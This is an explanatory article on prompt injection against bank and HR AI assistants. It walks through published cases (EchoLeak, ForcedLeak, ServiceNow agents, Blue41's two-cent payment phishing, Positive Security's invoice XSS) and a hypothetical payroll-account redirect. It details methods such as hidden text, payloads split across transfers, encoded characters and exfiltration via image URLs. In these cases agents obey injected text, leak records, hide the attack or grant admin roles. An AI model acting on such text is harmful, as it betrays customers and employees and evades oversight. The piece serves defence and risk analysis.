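# Prompt injection attacks on AI banking and HR applications, and how to protect them

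## What is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text in reply. The attacker places text in the model's input to make the model serve the attacker's purpose instead of the task the developer or user set. The attack matters to banks and human resources (HR) departments because outsiders write much of the text their systems process, including payment references, uploaded documents, emails and job applications.

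Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, tested the assistant in a European bank's app. The testers sent €0.02 to a target account and wrote the attack in the payment's description field. When the account holder asked for recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description and replied with a fake request to log in again, which appeared to come from the bank. This was a controlled demonstration, and the bank has since fixed the flaw.

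In hiring, the attacker is usually an applicant. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes real résumés with skills added in text the same colour as the page. A recruiter can't see this text, but the software that extracts text from the PDF ignores colour, so a model that scores applicants receives the hidden skills along with everything else. About 1% of the nearly 200,000 résumés in the study contained text hidden in this or a similar way.

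### How an application builds its prompt

Each time a language model has to answer, the application around it assembles a text, called the context, and submits it to the model. In a bank's assistant, the context usually starts with the developer's instructions, which cover what the assistant is for, which subjects it should avoid and how it should address people. The customer's question follows, with any earlier turns of the conversation. The application, rather than the model, then fetches the records needed to answer the question, such as the last thirty payments, and adds them to the context. A résumé screener works the same way, except that the instruction is to score an applicant against the job's requirements and the added material is the résumé.

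A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers label each part of the input with tags that name a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person asking, and "tool" for material fetched from elsewhere. Model makers train their models to give these roles different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes tool text as "outside content which should be incorporated, but never obeyed". But the tags are also tokens in the same sequence, and whether the model follows them depends on its training.

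### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of a failure in GPT-3, an OpenAI model. When he asked it to translate a passage that contained an order to write something else, the model followed the order. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older and well-understood attack on databases. Preamble, a security company, had probably found the flaw earlier but did not publish it at first, according to Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*. One of the earliest public victims was in recruitment. Within days a start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work, and users soon got it to promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

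SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A poorly written program builds its query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a username. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it and may reveal or delete an entire table. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and the visitor's text separately, as the placeholder's value. The database never interprets that value as a command, whatever it contains.

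In 2022, Willison hoped language models could have the same arrangement, with one channel for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted instructions and data separately, but injection through the data channel still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note saying that this fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

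*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database treats commands and values as different things, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or mark outside text more clearly. Both lower the odds that an injection works, but neither creates a separate channel for instructions. He therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He compares it instead to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should concentrate on limiting the damage.

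The analogy also fails because a database can store a value without understanding it, while an AI screener has to interpret a résumé to score it. An outsider's words must therefore affect the result, and it is hard to limit them to the right kind of effect.

Researchers have tried to measure how weak the boundary between instructions and data is. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation and offered a test that needs only a model's ordinary output. Ye and colleagues instead studied models' internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of the role tags, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the differences that the tags caused.

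The researchers then tested text that sounded like a user's message but was inside tool tags, roughly like an instruction hidden in a payment reference. If the tags had determined the model's internal activity, the classifier would have given "user" a probability near zero. In one model, it gave "user" 88% and "tool" 9%.

The same measurement correlated with success in real attacks. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment on a related attack. When they reworded the injected passages to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The classifier needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it to check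 closed commercial models.

### Direct and indirect, instructions and data

Direct injection comes from the person using the application, such as a customer who types into a bank's chat window to make the assistant disclose its instructions or someone else's records. Indirect injection comes from an attacker who puts instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, which Microsoft had built on GPT-4. Text hidden from a web page's viewer could steer the assistant when it read the page.

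Earlier concern had focused on malicious users. Greshake and colleagues showed that someone with no access to an application could control it by placing text where the application would later read it. They likened processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code. The sender of a two-cent payment could attack a banking assistant this way, and a job applicant could attack an AI screener without ever seeing it.

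*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, defines prompt injection more broadly, to include accidents. In one of its scenarios, an employer injects the text by putting an instruction in a job description to expose applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by using a language model to polish a résumé.

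Injections also differ in what the injected text contains. Instruction injection gives the model a command, for example to recommend the candidate. Data injection contains no command but adds false or hidden content, such as the invisible skills described above. More than 90% of the injections that Zhang and colleagues found were data only. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop these, because the model would correctly treat the résumé as data and still reach the wrong score.

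The definition of prompt injection also affects the count. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, a law firm briefing that repeats the same figures, treats data injections as separate from prompt injections. Under that definition, the share of affected résumés drops from about one in a hundred to under one in a thousand.

### Tools, agents and jailbreaking

Many applications let the model call tools, which are functions that do things such as look up a record or prepare a payment. The application describes the available tools in the context. When the model produces a request in the agreed format, ordinary code carries it out and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to finish a task, and each step may bring in more outside text. Attackers can also exploit the tool descriptions, which are in the same context as the user's instructions.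 PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow* describes how a changed description can steer an agent as effectively as rewritten instructions.

Even without tools, an injected assistant can mislead the person reading its answer, which is already harmful in a banking app. If the assistant has tools, the injection can also make it take actions. David C advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

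People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its maker's safety rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Willison (2024) argues that the two are different, while OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison worries that developers who treat the terms as synonyms will see prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and not their concern.

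His distinction is more useful for a bank. An injected request to show a customer a polite message with a link breaks no obvious safety rule, so a model that reliably refuses to discuss explosives might still comply. Prompt injection also leaves the model unchanged, unlike tampering with its training data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, treats such tampering as a separate family of attacks.

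### Its place in the OWASP list

Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's list of the ten main security risks for applications that use language models, most recently in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, a vote among practitioners made up three-quarters of the weight in the ranking. The other quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, a check that earlier editions lacked, and prompt injection would have missed the top ten on those incidents alone.

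Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low number of recorded incidents: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the number would also be low if few attackers had tried so far. Public databases are also a poor source of information about problems in a bank's private assistant, since a bank that repairs its own software has little reason to file an entry.

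The evidence is stronger for excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third, and Invicti found that the vote on it closely matched the incident record.

### What data theft requires

A successful injection does not by itself let anyone steal data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out three conditions that have to hold together:

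- The model has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted text, meaning any text that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send data out, which security specialists call exfiltration.

An HR assistant that can open employee files, read incoming email and send replies meets all three conditions. Stolen data often leaves by a less obvious route than email. For example, it can be included in the address of a link that a user clicks or an image that the application loads from an outside site. Willison lists fourteen cases he saw of this kind of theft affecting commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025. He says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took.

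That fix works against theft but doesn't prevent other harms. In the two-cent payment case, the assistant deceived the customer on the bank's own screen, without needing an outbound connection. An AI résumé screener with no tools can still put the wrong person on a shortlist.

### The applications at issue

Banks and HR departments meet the problem in six sorts of application, which differ in whose text they read and in how much they can do:

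- Customer assistants answer account holders' questions in a bank's app or on its website.
- Staff assistants search internal files and draft messages for employees, and some can send email or update records.
- Document readers summarise or check papers that someone else has supplied, such as loan applications and contracts. Courts use them too: Mintz reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers who had hidden white text in a petition to stop the court's AI tools from challenging it.
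- Résumé screeners score or rank applicants, often inside an applicant tracking system, the software in which an employer stores, sorts and moves job applications.
- HR help desks answer employees' questions about pay, leave and benefits, and may be able to change the records behind them.
- Customers' own agents act for an account holder, for instance by shopping or paying on their behalf. The bank did not build these agents and does not control what they read.

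## How can an attacker's text reach bank accounts and employee records?

An attacker's text must complete three steps to harm a bank or an employer. It enters through a field or document that the application reads. What it can do next depends on which records the model can read and which tools it can call. The attacker then has to receive the result, as data or as money. Willison's three conditions for data theft cover the same path, but an attacker who only wants to change a record, such as the account that receives someone's salary, doesn't need a way to send data out.

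### Where the text enters

Banks and employers collected text from outsiders long before they connected language models to it. In its list of fields that a banking assistant may read, Blue41 points out that nobody designed payment references or merchant names to keep instructions out. The table lists the main entry points, and its last column shows where someone has publicly demonstrated or carried out an attack.

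| Setting | Entry point | Who can write there | Cost of one attempt | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payment reference | Anyone who knows the account number | A cent or two | Tests on live bank assistants |
| Bank | Merchant name | A business the customer pays | A merchant account and one sale | None known |
| Bank | Invoice | A supplier, or someone posing as one | An email | Test on a live bank assistant |
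| Bank | Identity document | The person opening an account | An altered document, and the risk of a forgery charge | None known |
| Bank | Card dispute | The cardholder, or the merchant contesting the claim | One purchase | None known |
| Bank | Support message | Any customer, sometimes anyone | Nothing | Real account takeovers, but at Meta and not at a bank |
| HR | Résumé | Any applicant | Nothing | Real use by applicants |
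| HR | Candidate's message | Anyone with the recruiter's address | An email | Tests on email assistants |
| HR | Help-desk ticket | An employee, or anyone with an employee's login | Nothing for an insider | Test on ServiceNow |
| HR | Expense receipt | The employee, or the shop that issues it | A small purchase | None known |
| HR | Profile field | The employee | Nothing | None known |

The cheapest way to get text into a stranger's banking app is to put it in a payment reference. References on euro transfers between European banks are limited to 140 characters from a restricted set. In Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), testers got round both limits by splitting their text between two one-cent transfers, which the bank's assistant then combined. They also repeated some of the instructions in the chat, because they were wary of sending too many odd payments through a live bank,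 so the test doesn't show that the references would have been enough on their own. Banks can also see which account sent a transfer, which should discourage attackers who have only their own.

Uploaded files can hold far more text, and the person who uploads one often didn't write it. The same testers hid white text in a PDF invoice, which a business customer might give the bank's assistant to pay a supplier. A law firm warns in a Mondaq briefing that applicants can also hide text in a résumé's metadata, the descriptive fields stored with a PDF. Zeng and colleagues add zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen but still reach the model.

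There is no public evidence of prompt injection through identity documents, disputes or receipts. Zeng and colleagues cover attacks on identity checks, but those use deepfakes, not injected text. An application that extracts text from a receipt or a passport scan handles it much as a résumé screener handles a PDF, so the same method probably works. It may not appeal to attackers, though, since an employee who submits a doctored receipt does so under their own name.

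The attacker's text usually sits in a record until someone asks the assistant a routine question. The attacker doesn't choose when this happens or who asks, but that person's permissions may determine what the model can access.

### What the model can read and do

Every tool call runs under some login, and the database behind the tool checks that login's permissions. When an employee asks an HR assistant about her remaining leave, the application may pass on her own permissions, so the database returns only records she could open herself. Or it may use a service account, a login that belongs to the software and can open every employee's file. The developer then writes in the model's instructions that it should show people only their own records.

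Service accounts are simpler to set up because the developer makes one connection and doesn't have to pass each user's permissions to every system. But the privacy rule is then a sentence in the model's context, and injected text can lead the model to ignore it.

In David C's comparison, this makes the assistant a "confused deputy". An attacker who can't open a file gets the assistant to open it. Every permission check passes because the request comes from a login with the right to make it, and the checks don't cover whose instructions led to it.

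Running the assistant with the user's own permissions prevents direct injection from exposing other people's records. A customer who persuades the assistant to reveal everything it can reach gets only her own account, which she could see anyway. If the assistant runs on a service account instead, she might get every customer's account.

Indirect injection is harder to contain because the attacker writes the text but the assistant acts with someone else's permissions. An attacker can use a customer's permissions through a payment reference that the customer's assistant reads, or a payroll administrator's permissions through a ticket that the administrator's assistant reads. Per-user permissions therefore limit the loss to what that one person can see and do, which for an administrator may include most of the company's records.

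Attackers can abuse an AI assistant that has broad powers without tricking it, as happened with Meta's support assistant. According to Krebs on Security (2026), word spread on Telegram on 31 May 2026 that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing Instagram account as part of a password reset. Attackers used this to take over other people's accounts, including those of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that the abuse had gone on for months before Meta issued an emergency patch.

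Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, since the attackers simply asked. He has a point, because the assistant's task was to help people recover accounts, and it did that for the wrong people. The fault was letting a chatbot take anyone through the whole recovery process. A bank assistant that can change a customer's phone number would have the same weakness if it relied on the model to judge who was asking.

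Reach also depends on how much an agent does without a person. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, sort financial agents into four levels:

- At level 0, the agent only gives advice and people take every action.
- At level 1, it carries out types of transaction that people have approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
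- At level 2, it carries out a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review them periodically.
- At level 3, it manages a portfolio or a financial operation, and nobody checks individual transactions.

Mao and colleagues concentrate on levels 2 and 3, where they see a new kind of risk. That focus makes sense for stolen money. The scale is less helpful for stolen records, because an assistant at level 0 may be able to read a lot of data, and the Microsoft and Salesforce cases below began with an employee asking an ordinary question.

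An attacker's text can reach company data through AI agents that employees build without the security team's knowledge. Human Resources Director's *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (2026) covers the risk from employee-built agents. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets people build such agents without writing code. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which a simple injection made a travel-booking agent disclose credit card data and book a trip for $0. The person who builds an agent like this may think of it as a chat form and not realize that its connections give it access to customer records.

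### How the result gets back

The most direct way for stolen data to get out is through the assistant's reply, which appears on the attacker's screen if the attacker is chatting with the assistant. If a victim is reading instead, the reply can mislead them, as with the bank assistant's fake request to log in again.

An attacker who isn't in the conversation needs a way to get the data out. A link with the data in its address works only if somebody clicks it. An image with the data in its address is more dangerous, because the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears, and the owner of that address can read the data in the server's log. Developers limit this with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material.

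A list of approved sites doesn't prevent data theft if an attacker can collect data through one of them. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. An injection in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's policy allowed images from Google's documents site, and a Google Form on that site stores any data included in its web address. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

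An attacker can also get data out through an agent's tools. An agent that can send email can send the data directly, without a disguised address, and one that can edit records can copy data into a record the attacker is allowed to open. PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a spreadsheet assistant from Ramp, a finance software company, that could edit a sheet without asking for approval. An injection in imported data could make it insert a formula that sent figures to an outside address. Ramp told PromptArmor that it had resolved the problem on 16 March 2026.

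### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from the emails and files that its user can open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that one email from outside could make it leak them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient, so they pass the classifier that Microsoft uses to detect injections.
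2. Later the employee asks Copilot a work question. The application searches for relevant material and puts the attacker's email into the context next to internal documents.
3. The model follows the email and writes an answer that includes an image address with sensitive details in it. Copilot's output filter removed links in the usual format but missed a less common one.
4. The browser tries to load the image. The security policy would have blocked an unknown site, so the attackers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetched the outside address for them.

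The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The attacker could potentially have reached anything in the employee's mail and files without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip the abused kinds of link and image from incoming material. They also cite reports of new options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These options go further because they keep the whole message from the model, including any instructions in it, but Copilot may then miss something the user needs.

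Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system. The attackers were researchers, however, and no customer is known to have lost anything. Willison (2025) considered it less novel, describing it as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products.

TechRadar reports that a year later, the security company Varonis combined three flaws in an attack on the same assistant. The attack, which Varonis named SearchLeak, could take data from a user's inbox and stored files after one click. One flaw made Bing, another Microsoft service, send the outgoing request, much as EchoLeak had used Teams. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June 2026 and gave it the highest severity score, 10 out of 10.

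### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers and sales prospects, and Agentforce is its platform for AI agents. In July 2025, Noma Security told Salesforce about ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Agentforce. The attack started from a sales enquiry form that anyone on the internet could fill in. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the form's description field took about 42,000 characters, three hundred times as many as a payment reference.

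The Hacker News (2025) reports that when an employee asked the agent to process the new enquiry, the agent also followed the instructions in the description, which told it to look up other prospects' details and send them out in an image request. Salesforce's policy restricted such requests to approved domains, but one of those domains had expired and anyone could buy it for $5.

Salesforce took back the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for everything its agents produce. The company described this as protection against data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". The fix closed one route for data to leave, but attackers could still submit malicious instructions because a sales form has to accept text from strangers.

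Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that within months, researchers again put instructions in a public Salesforce enquiry form, and this time the agent returned the customer records by email. A list of trusted web addresses may not restrict email. The article also describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let text entered in a SharePoint form make connected actions send customer data to an attacker's email address. Both companies have patched the flaws.

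### Agents recruiting agents in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's software runs internal help desks, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. To test the risks of this, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells monitoring for such systems, created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He then had that user file a ticket with instructions in its description to provide the contents of a restricted ticket.

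An administrator then used an agent built to read and categorise tickets. That agent could not copy records, so it found another agent that could. The second agent opened the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the ticket of the attacker, a low-level user, who could then read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

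Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of the person who starts them. This design works well against direct injection, but here it gave a stranger's text the administrator's permissions. The default settings also put agents deployed to the same chat channel in one team and let each discover the others, so an administrator who thought she was using a harmless summariser had in effect started the whole team.

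ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation but did not change the product. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI". Customers must change the settings themselves to get protection, for example by requiring a person to approve each sensitive action or by splitting agents into narrow teams. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding, but anyone with the software can repeat the test.

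Per-user permissions also work only if the system correctly identifies the user. A separate ServiceNow flaw, which involved no prompt injection, let someone without a login impersonate another user and do whatever that user could do. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow fixed it in October 2025 and that there was no sign that attackers had used it.

### A payroll assistant, worked through

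No published case appears to describe an injection that changed a salary account or leaked a payroll file. The closest evidence is Adversa AI's *Workday Illuminate Agent Security Risks*, which concludes from the documentation of Workday, a maker of HR and payroll software, that its agent meets all three of Willison's conditions: it takes in content from outside partners, has access to personal and payroll data, and can send notifications and write to other systems. Adversa AI sells security services and did not demonstrate an attack. Workday (2026) has announced a service for testing and monitoring agents, and calls such tests "non-negotiable" for agents that handle payroll, benefits and financial data.

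Criminals already seek the kind of access such an agent could give them. Apostol (2026), in *Payroll Fraud*, describes attackers who pose as employees, persuade IT help desks to reset passwords, and then redirect salaries in systems such as Workday. Abnormal AI's *AI-Generated Payroll Redirect Targeting HR Personnel* (2026) describes a simpler attack, an email in an employee's name that asks HR for the form to change a bank account. Both attacks depend on deceiving a person, but if an assistant processed these requests, attackers would target the assistant instead.

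Suppose a company gives its payroll department an assistant that reads help-desk tickets, looks up employees, drafts replies and can change the bank account an employee's salary goes to. An attacker with an ordinary employee's login files a ticket about a missing payslip. Further down, the attacker adds a request, worded like an internal note, to send a senior manager's salary to a different account. When a payroll clerk later asks the assistant to work through the open payslip tickets, the model reads this one and, if the injection works, calls the update tool with the manager's employee number and the attacker's account number.

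Ordinary code now checks whether the call may run. The outcome depends on whose permissions it checks:

| Permissions behind the update | What they allow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's service account | Changing anyone's bank details | The change goes through |
| The payroll clerk's | Changing anyone's bank details, because that is the clerk's job | The change goes through, and the log names the clerk |
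| The ticket author's | Changing the author's own details | The system refuses the change |
| None, because the assistant has no update tool while it handles tickets | Nothing | The change can't happen |

The assistant in this table never exceeds the clerk's permissions, so an auditor who checked for that would find no violation, even though the manager's salary would go to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need a link or image to collect the money, because the company sends it on payday, and the manager may not notice anything until then.

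Checking the ticket author's permissions stops the attack because the assistant can then do only what the author is allowed to do. It would also stop an attacker from using a ticket to make the assistant copy the manager's salary into its replies, the method that worked in ServiceNow. But this makes the assistant less useful, because clerks often need records that the employee who raised the question can't see. The check also fails if the company can't be sure who the author is. Many help desks turn incoming emails into tickets, and a sender's name is easy to fake. An attacker with the manager's login would pass the check too, but could have changed the account without the assistant.

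Removing the update tool is the bluntest and most reliable remedy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's advice that a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security can't tolerate the remaining risk. Changing the account a salary is paid into looks like such a case, while explaining a payslip doesn't. Even without the tool, the assistant could falsely tell the clerk that the manager had requested the change, and the clerk might make it by hand.

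The risk is greater if the attacker uses data injection, which plants false information without giving any orders. A ticket in a manager's name might say only that her old bank account has closed and give a new number. Payroll departments receive honest tickets like this all the time, so the model has no outsider's instruction to recognise. Someone has to confirm the request with the manager, using contact details the company held before the ticket arrived.

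## What have researchers done to real banking assistants?

Two security companies published attacks on live banking assistants in 2026. Blue41 got a bank's assistant to show a customer a phishing message. Positive Security got the assistant at its own business bank to produce code that ran inside a customer's logged-in session. Neither company took any money. In another test, 24 language models played the part of a bank's assistant. Separately, someone hid an instruction to pay $5,000 on a web page. Neither of these two cases involved a bank's own system.

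### A phishing message in the bank's own app

Thomas Vissers and Tim Van hamme lead Blue41, an initiative of DistriNet, a research group at the Belgian university KU Leuven. Blue41's current account of the case describes the client only as "a leading European bank". An earlier version dated 29 April, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), named the client as Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Blue41 gives no reason for the change on the current page.

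The attacker only had to send the two-cent payment, and needed neither the customer's phone nor any malware. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the payment's description entered the model's context, and the assistant replied with the description's fake request to log in again.

The demonstration ended there. A real customer would still have to click a link and enter their login details. But people who would distrust such a request in an email might accept it here, because it appears in the bank's app as the answer to their question. The assistant can also mention their real payments, which an ordinary phishing email can't.

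The bank already had guardrails, which are filters that check the text going into or out of the model. Blue41 shows that a filter can catch a crude injection with high confidence and still fail to reliably distinguish a carefully worded one from ordinary transaction data. Legitimate payment descriptions also contain requests, such as to confirm receipt or quote an invoice number. The attacker's text looked harmless on its own and became dangerous only when the application gave it to a model that was answering a customer, a combination the filter didn't check.

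Some readers thought Blue41 had overstated the danger. On a discussion forum in June, one objected that the victim has to receive money from a stranger, ask the assistant about it and then click the link. Vissers, posting there as tvissers (2026) in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, agreed that this was "not a one-click account takeover". But he disputed the second condition, because any question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions is enough. He is right, and this makes the attack much more practical because the customer never has to notice the two cents, although the click is still a real obstacle.

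Another reader complained that Blue41 had offered no proof that the attack worked. A third tested a small part of it by sending the example message between two of his own accounts. The message fitted within the 140 characters and the transfer went through. This shows that such a text can reach a customer, but not that a model will obey it. Blue41 also benefits when people worry about AI agents, because it sells monitoring for them, one of the four defences it recommends. However, when it first published the case, it named the client, who could have contradicted it. Positive Security also later got text from payment references to affect a live assistant.

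Blue41 discussed several remedies with the bank: keeping payment descriptions away from the model when a question doesn't need them, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links, and watching for unusual replies. Blue41 reports that it and the bank then confirmed the fix, but it doesn't say which remedies the bank chose. Willison wrote in the same discussion that this omission frustrated him. The choice matters because restricting links would stop this message but leave the assistant open to other injected text.

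### Code running in a customer's session

Positive Security first found an ordinary web flaw in a new assistant at its own bank, which it doesn't name. The assistant could search transactions and add payees. A tester asked it to add a payee whose name was a piece of HTML, the markup that tells a browser how to lay out a page. When the assistant repeated the name in its reply, the browser treated the HTML as part of the page.

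This flaw is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. A website displays text from someone else without first making it safe, and the browser runs any code in that text as if it were the website's own. Developers have long been able to prevent this by encoding the text, which replaces the characters that open an HTML tag with harmless equivalents, but this assistant's replies often went to the browser unencoded.

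Something in the system blocked the tester's first attempt to run code, but a less common method worked within two minutes of his first using the chatbot. The testers then made the page load a script from their own server. The script ran with the customer's login, so it could send requests to the bank as the customer. In the demonstration, it fetched only the account holder's email address and sent it to an outside server. A content security policy might have stopped the browser from loading the script or sending data out, but the bank didn't have one.

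According to Positive Security, the only remaining protection against such a script emptying the account was multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code on the customer's phone. The testers did not try to make a payment, so nobody has shown how well this protection would have worked. It would probably not have protected the account's data, because the customer had already logged in.

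At this point the flaw could hurt only someone who typed the code into their own chat, so an attacker would have had to persuade the victim to paste it. Prompt injection removed that need because the assistant reads invoices and payment references that other people write. An outsider could put the code in one of those, and the model would pass it to the customer's browser.

The testers first put the code in the white text of their PDF invoice, which a customer would upload with an ordinary request to add the supplier as a payee. For the attack to work, the assistant also had to repeat the supplier's strange name in full, so the testers noted in the hidden text that the name was unusual and asked for it to be checked. The bank's safeguards intervened more often when the testers instead wrote a blunt order to the AI. Blue41 had found the same weakness in the filter it faced.

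The testers also got HTML through payment references, which had looked like a much harder route because the rules for euro transfers forbid the characters that HTML needs. On a conventional banking page, that restriction would make this sort of attack very unlikely to work. The testers encoded the forbidden characters and asked the model to decode them, and the model did so, which removed a protection that the payment system had provided by accident.

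This second demonstration is weaker than the first because the user's own question repeated some of the instructions. But Positive Security's summary suggests that asking for the month's transactions is enough to trigger the attack. The company also wrote shorter versions that might fit into a single reference, but it doesn't report testing them.

The attack might also have affected other customers. During the tests, the bank's system automatically passed one conversation to a human support agent. If the agent's software displayed the chat in the same way, the code would have run in the agent's session, which might have had access to other customers' records. Positive Security did not test this.

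The bank at first wrongly classified the flaw as "scoped only to your user", meaning that a customer could use it against nobody else. That would make sense if customers could enter code only by typing it into their own chats, but the bank's reviewers had overlooked that the assistant also read documents that other people could have written. The bank accepted this after Positive Security explained it.

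Positive Security reported the problem to the bank on 13 July and followed up on 15 July. The bank replied to the follow-up within nine minutes, and about two and a half hours later said the problem should now be fixed. When the testers tried again, the assistant's replies seemed to always be encoded.

Encoding stops the browser from running injected code, but the model can still follow injected instructions. Positive Security mentions no change to how the assistant treats text in invoices or references, so an attacker might still be able to make it write a misleading message in plain words, as Blue41 did.

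Positive Security calls the flaw easy to find, but only someone with a business account at that bank could look for it. Few researchers hold accounts at many banks, and testing a live bank without its consent carries legal risk. Two published cases are therefore weak evidence of how many banks have similar problems.

### Twenty-four models playing a bank's assistant

*I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) covers far more systems, but its title is misleading because Leal did not attack any bank's chatbot. He set up 24 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each as a bank's customer-service assistant, and attacked those. This method doesn't support his statement that the weaknesses appeared "across deployed chatbot systems". Milton Leal leads applied AI research at TELUS Digital, which provides customer-service technology and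 sells software for testing AI applications.

His figures appear to come from the first edition of a benchmark that his employer published in November 2025, which also tested 24 models. TELUS Digital (2026) describes the method in its announcement of the second edition. The researchers gave every model the role of a bank's assistant and told it which topics it could and couldn't help with. A customised AI model then wrote messages to coax or trick the assistant into breaking those rules.

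All of these attacks are direct injection, and many are close to jailbreaking. The forbidden subjects included terrorism, self-harm and discrimination as well as private data and fraud, so a high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean a model would leak customers' records.

Leal gives three examples of what the attacks produced:

- A message that posed as a researcher's enquiry got a model to explain how the bank scored creditworthiness, with exact weights for payment history, use of available credit and mix of accounts.
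- A simple request about formatting got a model to write detailed eligibility documentation of a kind that only bank staff should see.
- A message that treated any refusal as a system malfunction got a model to invent several paragraphs of praise from satisfied customers.

Leal calls the scoring rules "proprietary" and warns that fraud rings could use such answers. But he doesn't mention loading a real bank's rules into the models, and TELUS Digital describes only the role and the permitted topics. A model that has never seen a bank's rules can still produce a convincing set of weights, since public guides to credit scores often list them. If the models did this, their answers could mislead a borrower or embarrass the bank, but they would not help a fraudster get past its checks. The test would have been more informative if the researchers had given each model a known secret and checked whether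 it revealed it.

Leal calls a model "exploitable" if at least some of the attacks on it worked. The success rate ranged from about 1% against the most resistant model to over 64% against the least. Applying the same label to both makes some sense, because an attacker can easily try again, but the label doesn't show how much the models differ, which a bank choosing one would most want to know.

The scoring was also strict with models that declined and then provided related information anyway, which TELUS Digital calls "refuse-but-engage". The benchmark counts every such answer as a failure. That seems right when the model reveals what it has just refused to discuss, but harsh when the answer is only related to the forbidden subject.

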